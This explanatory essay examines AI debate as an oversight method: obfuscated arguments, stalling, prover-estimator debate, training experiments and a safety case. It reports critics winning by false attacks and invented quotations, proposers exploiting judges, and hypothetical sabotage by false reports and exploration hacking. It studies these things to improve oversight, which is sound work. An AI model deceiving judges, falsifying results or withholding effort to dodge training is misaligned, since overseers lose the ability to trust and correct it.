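Kenton and colleagues explain in their blog post that they can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because, after training, they would keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side whatever the facts are. In their view, if false attacks make the proposer produce solutions that are correct and very hard to criticise, the critic has served its purpose. But they admit that critics who shout about catastrophic flaws fall short of this ideal.

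This defence is in tension with another part of the same post, which says that rewarding a model for bad behaviour in training may make it behave badly elsewhere, and presents debate as a way to prevent this. The critic is rewarded for lying, and discarding its answers doesn't remove what the shared network learned by producing them. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work, so their results don't yet show whether this is a real problem.

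### Are false attacks obfuscated arguments?

The successful lies in these mathematics debates were mostly false attacks on correct work, and they weren't obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument defeats the honest debater because nobody can find its flaw. Anyone can expose an invented quotation by looking at the solution, or a false charge of misreading by looking at the question. An outburst in capital letters may not contain an argument. These tactics worked because the judge didn't check, or because the proposer had no chance to answer.

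Vague attacks are slightly closer to obfuscated arguments. A critic who calls a solution inadequate without saying where it fails resembles Bob when he insists that Alice's long, honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But the problem Barnes and Christiano described arises only when arguments are too long to check, and the solutions in these experiments were short enough for a competent mathematician to check line by line.

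Giving critics a way to express honest uncertainty wouldn't necessarily help. Some critics in the Gemini experiments were told to direct the judge to a suspicious step if they couldn't find a definite error. This could help a critic who knows an answer is wrong but can't locate the mistake. But the critic in the derivative example called a step suspicious in a correct solution, and its warning looked just like one from a critic with good reason for doubt.

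The Gemini team found one sign that knowing the truth isn't enough to win. They based some critics' rewards on the correct answers, which the critics weren't shown. The critics that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly.

Obfuscation is one possible explanation, since a critic might recognise a wrong answer without being able to find the error behind it. But Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Persuasion was also difficult because showing that a step was wrong didn't settle whether the final answer was wrong, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. The critics' private reasoning could help separate these explanations by showing whether critics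 who failed to convince the judge had found the mistake.

Training may also favour crude tactics because they are easier to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own solution. A critic can reuse a false accusation thousands of times with small changes, but a dishonest proposer would have to build a new obfuscated argument for each problem, and has little reason to learn how while simpler tactics still fool the judge.

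## Does stalling or sheer length help the dishonest side?

A debate can be long because the argument has many steps, because each turn has many words, or because there are many turns. Only the number of steps can make an argument obfuscated. The physics debates had short turns, but the tree of claims behind them could be large. By contrast, a 3,000-word speech may contain only a two-step argument, and a debater can spend twenty turns asking the same question.

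A debate's length can hurt Alice, the honest debater, in three ways. If there are too few turns, she may run out before she has answered Bob. If the turns are too wordy, the judge may miss the one sentence that matters or mistake length for quality. If Bob's argument has too many steps, Alice can't find the flaw herself.

### How a few surprises can use up a debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes stalling with a simple mathematical model in which the world is a long list of facts and each debater reveals one per round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge runs out of patience and works out how likely the answer is, given the facts revealed. The debaters never lie in this model, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it, so a debater who wants to stall has to do it with true facts.

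He does this by raising an unlikely problem, and Alice has to use a turn to mention its equally unlikely fix.

Suppose the question is whether a traveller should go to Alaska or Bali, and Alaska is right. The judge starts out 30 per cent confident in Alaska. Alice knows a fact that would settle the matter, which is that the traveller's sister is getting married there that week. But Bob knows three surprising facts of his own, and he speaks first in each round:

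1. Bob says that the airline has cancelled the traveller's flight. Alice says that it has already booked another one.
2. Bob says that the hotel has closed. Alice says that the owner has moved the booking to a hotel next door.
3. Bob says that a landslide has blocked the road from the airport. Alice says that a ferry is running instead.
4. Bob has nothing left to say. Alice mentions the wedding.

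With four rounds, the judge ends up almost certain of Alaska. With three, Alice has answered every problem but hasn't mentioned the wedding, so the judge is back to 30 per cent confidence in Alaska and picks Bali. If she mentions the wedding earlier, she has to leave one problem unanswered, so the judge thinks the trip is impossible. She loses either way, although everything Bob said was true and she had an answer to all of it.

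Bob can do more damage if each problem takes several facts to explain away. The table shows how many turns Alice needs in total, including one for the wedding.

| Problems Bob can raise | Facts needed to answer each | Turns Alice needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 31 |

In the last row, Bob uses ten turns and Alice needs 31. In the model, the result is always correct if there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, because Alice can then reveal all of them herself. With one round fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible. The first Alaska debate has seven relevant facts (the wedding, three problems and three fixes), but Alice needs only four rounds because Bob raises the problems himself.

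Sometimes Bob only has to stall. If Alice has to show that all twelve parts of a machine work, and the judge will believe her only after hearing about each one, she needs twelve turns. Bob can talk about something irrelevant until the debate ends.

### How realistic is the model?

The judge in this model is excellent at calculating probabilities, but it naively treats each fact as if someone had picked it at random, even though Bob searched for unfavorable ones. A sensible person who had heard Alice answer two strange problems might expect her to have an answer to the third.

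Alice also can't summarise, because debaters in the paper's model can only reveal single facts. In a real debate, she could say that the traveller has dealt with every travel problem and challenge Bob to name one that is still open. The paper suggests that such high-level claims would often make debates more efficient.

Stalling also works less well when each fact is a separate piece of evidence, as with reviews by different customers. One more bad review shifts the judge's opinion a little but can't cancel all the good ones. If both debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge may be able to stop early. Suppose Alice is five points ahead and Bob's latest fact was worth one point. His remaining facts are worth at most one point each, so he can't catch up in the four rounds left.

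The paper also proposes checking how much the result depends on who speaks last, and treating a large difference as a warning sign. Suppose the judge ends up 20 per cent confident in a claim if one debater speaks last and 80 per cent if the other does. In the model, the debaters do equally well with any answer in that range, so even perfect play can produce an answer that is wrong by 30 percentage points or more. Experimenters could easily run this check on real debates, though a large difference wouldn't show that stalling caused it.

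### Has anyone measured stalling?

None of the experiments with people or language models seems to have measured how many dishonest wins were due to stalling. The OpenAI team described a debater stalling in a physics debate but didn't count how often this happened. The studies of hidden stories did classify judges' errors. The categories closest to stalling were honest debaters failing to respond and judges stopping too early, but both can happen without anyone stalling.

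Most later experiments fixed the number of turns in advance; Carro and colleagues, for instance, gave every debater three. A dishonest debater could have wasted an opponent's turns on side issues, but readers can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether this happened.

Researchers could test for stalling by taking debates that the dishonest side won and adding two rounds. If the honest debater used the extra time to answer a remaining point and the judge then changed sides, the original limit was probably too short. A control group in which judges only reread the debate would help, because some judges change their minds without seeing new arguments.

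### Do more turns help language models?

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment compared debates of three depths. In the shortest version, a judge assessed a proposer's solution with no critic. The second version added a critique, and the third also included a rebuttal by the proposer.

The researchers picked the best of several samples as a cheap substitute for training the models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 50,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model then read the debate about each solution and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct.

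With these scores, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the critic picked the critique that did the most damage to a solution and the proposer picked the solution that survived best. They could also vary how selective each side was. For example, a proposer that draws ten times from the pool of 50 and keeps the highest-scoring solution gets the top one about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw.

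The main experiments used Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, and the team repeated them with other models. There were 28 questions from three sources:

- LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles
- miniF2F, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs

The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in some attempts but no more than 60 per cent of them.

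Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge liked could lower accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer won more often as it became more selective, but its solutions were less accurate. It was winning dishonestly, because the judge accepted more wrong solutions. But on the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic reduced judge exploitation on the programming and Lean tasks. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer also won more often. The extra turn apparently helped proposers defend faulty proofs, which may be partly because their instructions forbade them to concede. More turns help the honest side only if the judge can tell a good reply from a bad one, and a judge that can't run Lean may have no good way to tell whether a proof step works.

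The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because the models produced more text. They let proposers without a critic think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

### Does a stronger critic matter?

Adding a critic helped, but choosing the most damaging critique or the best rebuttal made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment calls this a null result but doesn't claim that a better critic is useless. The estimates became noisier as the critic became more selective, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Some of the questions may also have been too easy once there was any critic.

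Results also varied by question, which the average doesn't show. A more selective critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the best critiques gave a specific input that made the program fail.

One of these problems asks for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a star with two arms, each one step long, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic tried this case, also got 6, and then insisted that the formula must be wrong for larger stars. The judge gave the proposer a 59 per cent chance of being right. With a stronger critique, in which the critic argued that the answer for the two-armed star should be 4, the judge put that chance at zero.

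The correct answer is 5. The first move goes to the end of one arm and the second returns to the centre. From there, it takes three more moves on average to reach the other end. The strong critique was right that the formula failed, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge seems to have responded to a confidently stated calculation that it hadn't checked, although this time that helped the honest side.

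On another problem, a more selective critic made things worse. The proposer's program searched for the cheapest combination of machines by repeatedly discarding a third of the options. This is safe only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. The critic pointed out that rounding could break this pattern, but the program still found the cheapest option in the critic's "concrete failing case". Even the strongest critique contained no input that made the program fail.

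This looks a little like an obfuscated argument, because the critic was right to reject the solution but couldn't prove it. But the critic was told to attack every solution, so its attack doesn't show that it knew this one was wrong. It had also identified a suspicious step, and a short script comparing the program with an exhaustive search on small random inputs would probably have found a failure quickly.

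A follow-up comment on the post suggests that having several critiques matters more than having a harsh one. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of samples to find the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

These results are only a rough guide to training. Trained critics reused the same tricks on many mathematics problems, and picking the best sample can't reproduce that. The debates here also had at most three turns.

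### When do more words help the liar?

Critics without a word limit won almost every debate in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues. This is the clearest evidence that wordiness can help the dishonest side.

Most experiments would miss this effect because they limit both sides equally, which is sensible for studying rhetoric but prevents the liar from winning by writing more. The debaters' instructions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* set a maximum number of words per argument and ruled out a summary at the end. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) pairs a neutral explanation of the right answer with an emotional defence of a wrong one, with the same word limit for both.

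Equal limits aren't always fair, however, because a false accusation may take ten words and the calculation that refutes it a hundred.

Extra words can also hurt an honest critic. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics had to look for mistakes in front of the judge. They often announced several flaws, realised they were wrong, and only then found a real one. By that point, the judge had good reason to distrust them. Private reasoning would let a critic discard its false starts before the judge sees them.

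### How much does the judge need to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* proves that the judge may need to read only a few bits of the debate, even if an argument has very many steps.

The basic method treats a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob writes down the result of every gate, and Alice names a gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, result and two inputs.

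For a circuit with 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits, 10 to name a gate and three to check it. For about a million gates, the judge reads 23. For 2¹⁰⁰ gates, the judge would still read only 103, although nobody could write out the computation.

The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If checking a debate normally takes a long calculation, one debater writes out that calculation and the other points to a mistake in it. This extends the result to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The paper says that a question with a million bits of input needs only around 20 queries, which is roughly the minimum when every bit matters. The method itself can take more. If the calculation that checks the debate has as many gates as the square of the input's length, the method needs 43 queries, still tiny compared with a million. Checking bits at random instead wouldn't save the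 judge much, since it would still take at least 17.

The debate can be far longer than the part the judge reads. If the judge reads 20 bits, the debate may need up to about a million rounds, because the debaters don't know in advance which parts will matter.

All this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the faulty gate. An ordinary computer can find it almost instantly among a million gates, but not in any practical amount of time among 2¹⁰⁰. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with judges whose inner workings the debaters can't analyse, such as language models.

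Another method in the paper makes the connection to obfuscated arguments clearer. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a single bit that the judge can check. If the circuit has 100 levels, the judge reads about 101 bits, and nobody has to write out the whole computation. But Alice has to know which input to choose at each of her 50 or so turns. If only one choice is right each time and she guesses, her chance of getting them all right is about one in a quadrillion.

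Extra turns solve Alice's problem in the Alaska debate because she already knows every reply. They also helped in the programming debates, where a critic could settle the debate with one failing input. They wouldn't help her in the 100-level circuit, where she already has enough turns to reach the bottom and the judge has very little to read, because she doesn't know which way to go. No experiment has yet varied the number of steps in an argument while keeping the words and turns constant, so we can infer little from the results on stalling and wordiness about how honest debaters would cope with thousands of steps.

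## Can the rules of debate defeat obfuscated arguments?

The simplest way to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in an argument too large to search is to ban such arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this by making a debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest debater then needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of questions for the human judge stays fixed however long the argument is. For example, if models draft a legal contract, a human rater might read only a few sentences of it, whatever its length. But the method excludes every argument too long to write out, including honest ones, and recursion was meant to handle such arguments.

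In June 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps recursion but changes who has to find the mistake.

### How the new rules work

One debater, the prover, answers a question and argues for the answer. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. Either may be dishonest. In earlier forms of recursive debate, the opponent chose which sub-claim to attack, so an honest opponent who couldn't find the flaw had to guess. Here the prover chooses the sub-claim, and after the opening it gains only by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

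Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator says how likely "yes" is. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
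3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. After each one, a random draw with that probability marks the sub-claim true or false, and the estimator may take the earlier results into account.
4. If these results together support the claim, it counts as true for this round. The prover gains or loses the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on whether it named the right direction. "About right" earns nothing.
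5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that one.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains or loses the difference between the verdict and the estimator's probability.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The possible rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so a debater who is caught late loses more than it could have gained earlier. In the last round, the prover must also supply the underlying evidence without seeing the rest of the debate. This stops it from adapting the evidence to the attack, much as questioning an earlier copy of a debater did in OpenAI's physics debates.

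### The factoring argument again

Suppose a dishonest prover argues that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. An honest estimator runs a primality test and gives "prime" a probability close to zero. The random draw then almost never matches the prover's answer, so the prover rarely gets the initial reward.

It could still make up for this later by catching the estimator in a mistake. For simplicity, suppose the debate has reached a range that both sides know contains exactly one of the two primes. The prover claims the range contains no factors and splits it in half. As far as either side can tell, the prime is equally likely to be in each half.

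The estimator gives the first half a 50 per cent chance of containing no factors. If the draw marks that half as empty, the estimator gives the second half a zero per cent chance of being empty; otherwise, it gives the second half a 100 per cent chance. The two halves are therefore never both empty, which matches the estimator's earlier figure of zero for the whole range, so the prover has caught no inconsistency.

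The prover must now pick a half and say whether 50 per cent is too high or too low. It doesn't know where the prime is, so its guess is no better than a coin toss.

The real number would take about a thousand splits, but suppose the judge can check what is left after ten. The estimator gives the remaining range a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being empty. If the prover says this estimate is too low, it gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 out of 1,024 such debates and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other one. The gains and losses cancel exactly, as they also do if the prover says the estimate is too high.

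So the prover gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw, but it would have received the initial reward for saying that RSA-2048 isn't prime. The honest estimator only has to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, which doesn't require finding a factor.

### What the proof leaves open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for any dishonest prover. Whatever its strategy, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth on average. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more.

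The proof constructs the estimator by starting with even odds on everything and correcting the odds whenever the prover could tell them apart from the true answers. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction depends on the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough estimator of modest size exists, but training would have to find one in some other way.

The upper bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, because the estimator has to represent the probability of every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 66 have more than 10¹⁹. A real model might be much smaller than the bound, but a reasonable size is guaranteed only if each round has few sub-claims.

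The guarantee holds on average over many questions and concerns what training rewards. The judge may still side with the wrong debater on a particular question.

### When can an honest prover win?

An estimator can also be dishonest, denying a true claim by casting a little doubt on every sub-claim. Whether this works depends on how fragile the prover's argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ. Suppose that, under the estimator's probabilities, each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and for any dependence between errors on different sub-claims. The same ρ determines the resources debate requires in the work by Li and colleagues.

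For the claim that needs the support of most of 99 papers, ρ is about 4 if 66 papers support it and 50 if only 50 do, since one bad paper would then overturn it. The argument from 66 papers is fairly stable, but the argument from 50 isn't, because the estimator can assign probabilities on the assumption that exactly one of the 50 is bad and each is equally likely to be the one. Each paper then has only a 2 per cent chance of being bad, but the conclusion is certainly false.

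If rewards grow by a factor of four each round, the three possible rewards in a debate with one split and a final check are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The estimator can lie by giving the true claim a probability of zero, which avoids losing the initial 1/16. If it then rates the papers honestly, its probabilities are inconsistent and it loses 1/4. It has to doubt the papers as well to avoid this, and the judge then checks the one that the prover picks.

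| | 66 supporting papers | 50 supporting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad papers needed to overturn the claim | 17 | 1 |
| Average doubt the estimator casts on each paper | 26% | 2% |
| Initial reward it avoids paying | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average loss at the final check | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Lying lowers the estimator's reward with the first argument but raises it with the second. The rules could prevent that gain by making rewards grow by a factor of 50 instead of four. The estimator would then save only 1/2,500, or 0.0004, by denying the claim.

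But this also leaves the honest prover with an initial reward of only 0.0004, which is hard to detect among the random gains and losses of training. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 125,000 if ρ is 50.

### True claims with fragile arguments

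The remaining problem therefore affects honest provers. A prover may know that a claim is true and be able to answer every question about its argument correctly, but still fail to establish the claim because the argument is fragile.

A long mathematical proof is the clearest example, since a single wrong step can invalidate it. If a correct proof has 1,000 steps, a dishonest estimator can claim that one of them is wrong and give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. Unless the rewards grow very steeply, the prover gains too little from exposing a 0.1 per cent error in the estimate for a step.

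If provers can't find stable arguments that they understand, the developer should at least be able to tell. The provers' average reward falls below a level that the developer can calculate in advance, which shows that training hasn't worked. This is much better than trusting false answers, though it is of little use to someone who needs the answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial remedy that works when a claim has plenty of independent evidence. The prover can restructure the argument as a series of majority votes, so that a few mistakes don't change the result. The proof assistant Lean could check the mathematical steps, and debate could be used for the fuzzier claims.

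The votes help only if the evidence is independent, and the rules include no way to check this. If nine clinical trials of a drug all used the same mislabelled batch, for example, they share one mistake and don't count as nine separate pieces of evidence. A false claim might then win the vote, which adds to the problem of true claims failing.

### The dispute about the result

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. They wrote that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and that they hadn't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

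Barnes said she was really impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that rely on recursion. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute who isn't one of the paper's authors, raised the objection. In complexity theory, a protocol is sound if a dishonest prover can't benefit from giving a false answer, and complete if an honest prover can establish a true one. Pfau suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments should only be a problem for completeness. He thought most people familiar with the problem hadn't known this, so the result should significantly change their views.

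Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. The challenge in 2020 was to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had never claimed that soundness was impossible, since a judge can achieve it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

The 2020 definition supports Barnes here, because its last condition describes an honest debater who can't show that her own large argument deserves trust. But the new rules are still better than ignoring every large argument, because they let an honest prover win with a large argument if it is stable. How much better depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which neither side claimed to know.

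Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was discussing the first preprint, which defined stability as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected a mistake in that version's main theorem and adopted the looser definition above, which tolerates some accumulation of error but requires more training.

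Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things a debater knows can be supported by a compact, stable argument. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed, if any part was. Such a protocol could accept some large, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate can't.

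To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed debating questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof an author would naturally choose. Pfau admitted it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

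### Other ways to beat the estimator

A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar and that the estimator can look at the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the protection fails. Such an argument would still fool the judge, though it wouldn't be obfuscated under the 2020 definition, because one side could find the flaw.

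Charlie Steiner raised the problem of a biased judge, such as one who always rates cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover writes the sub-claims and picks which one goes to the judge, so it can exploit the bias. The estimator then loses either by disagreeing with the judge or by matching the judge's inconsistent views. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and said it could make the result unsafe even if the debaters played perfectly. False attacks that a judge believes, like those in the mathematics experiments, are a problem of this kind, and the theorem doesn't protect against them.

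A more radical response is to drop the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends methods for checking a single prover to problems that need human judgement. Its reason is that it may not be realistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful.

### Training language models under these rules

Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models in *When Debate Fails*. They used QuALITY, the question set from the debates about hidden stories. Each debate began with the claim that one of the multiple-choice answers was correct. The prover split the claim into sub-claims, the estimator gave them probabilities, and the prover chose one to pursue. A stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the last claim several times, and the majority result decided the verdict on that claim.

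Both debaters, the prover and the estimator, started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover only after every fifth batch. This follows the theory, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it.

The rewards followed the theory less closely. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts, using the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the estimated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The prover's reward encouraged it to find sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct final answers. In the original rules, the prover gets no direct reward for being correct and learns to be honest only because lying isn't rewarded.

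Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent without a clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days.

A sample debate with the 3-billion model suggests why. The first sub-claim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator had access to the whole passage but gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout. When sub-claims are this poorly connected, checking the last one doesn't show whether the original answer was right.

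This wasn't obfuscation, because a prover that can't write a relevant sub-claim isn't hiding a flaw in a carefully built argument. Guan and Hou say that they didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and that their debates were too shallow for many of the cases where obfuscation should arise.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because good incentives don't guarantee that a model can learn from them. This is a fair warning, and the proof has a similar gap, since an estimator can exist without training being able to find it. But they also list small models and limited computing power as likely causes, and noisy verdicts from the stronger model made learning even harder. They write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. The experiment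 shows that this set-up didn't work with these models, but leaves open whether more capable ones would learn to play honestly.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and one risk is that it sabotages the work by reporting false results. The developer must show four things:

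- Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
- Debaters who play those strategies give correct answers almost all the time.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments mainly threaten the second claim. Since nobody can check the system's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would write out every argument and counter-argument and have simulated human judges rule on every path. This would expose an obfuscated argument, but it would take far too much computation to run. The developer therefore needs a proof that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure. Showing that the system's arguments look sound or that it wins most of its debates isn't enough.

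The word "nearly" means the argument depends on stability again, because the developer must also show that slightly different probabilities wouldn't change the answers. Buhl and colleagues didn't know what could support this, so they left that part of the argument blank. They note that an unstable question should produce no answer instead of a false one. A company could therefore use the system safely without stability, but it would get little research done if most of the questions it asked were unstable.

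The new rules may also bring back an older tactic, in which a dishonest prover defines the same term differently in different sub-claims, as with "the iceberg's displacement" in the physics debates. Judges might not notice if they see only the final sub-claim. Cross-examination was designed to catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and Buhl and colleagues hope that someone will combine the two.

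For the first claim, the developer needs evidence that neither model is holding back. A model might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For instance, an estimator could avoid ever using a good counter-argument to keep people from learning about it. One possible check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward then drops sharply, the earlier training had missed something. Buhl and colleagues regard the lack of reliable guarantees here as a major gap.

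They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. They want experiments to test, among other things, whether stability is a real problem and whether obfuscated arguments emerge as the theory predicts. Irving, replying to Barnes, similarly said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and that his team hoped to build datasets designed to detect it. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and aiming to get the right answer with very high reliability. She argued that beating a baseline by a small but statistically significant margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.
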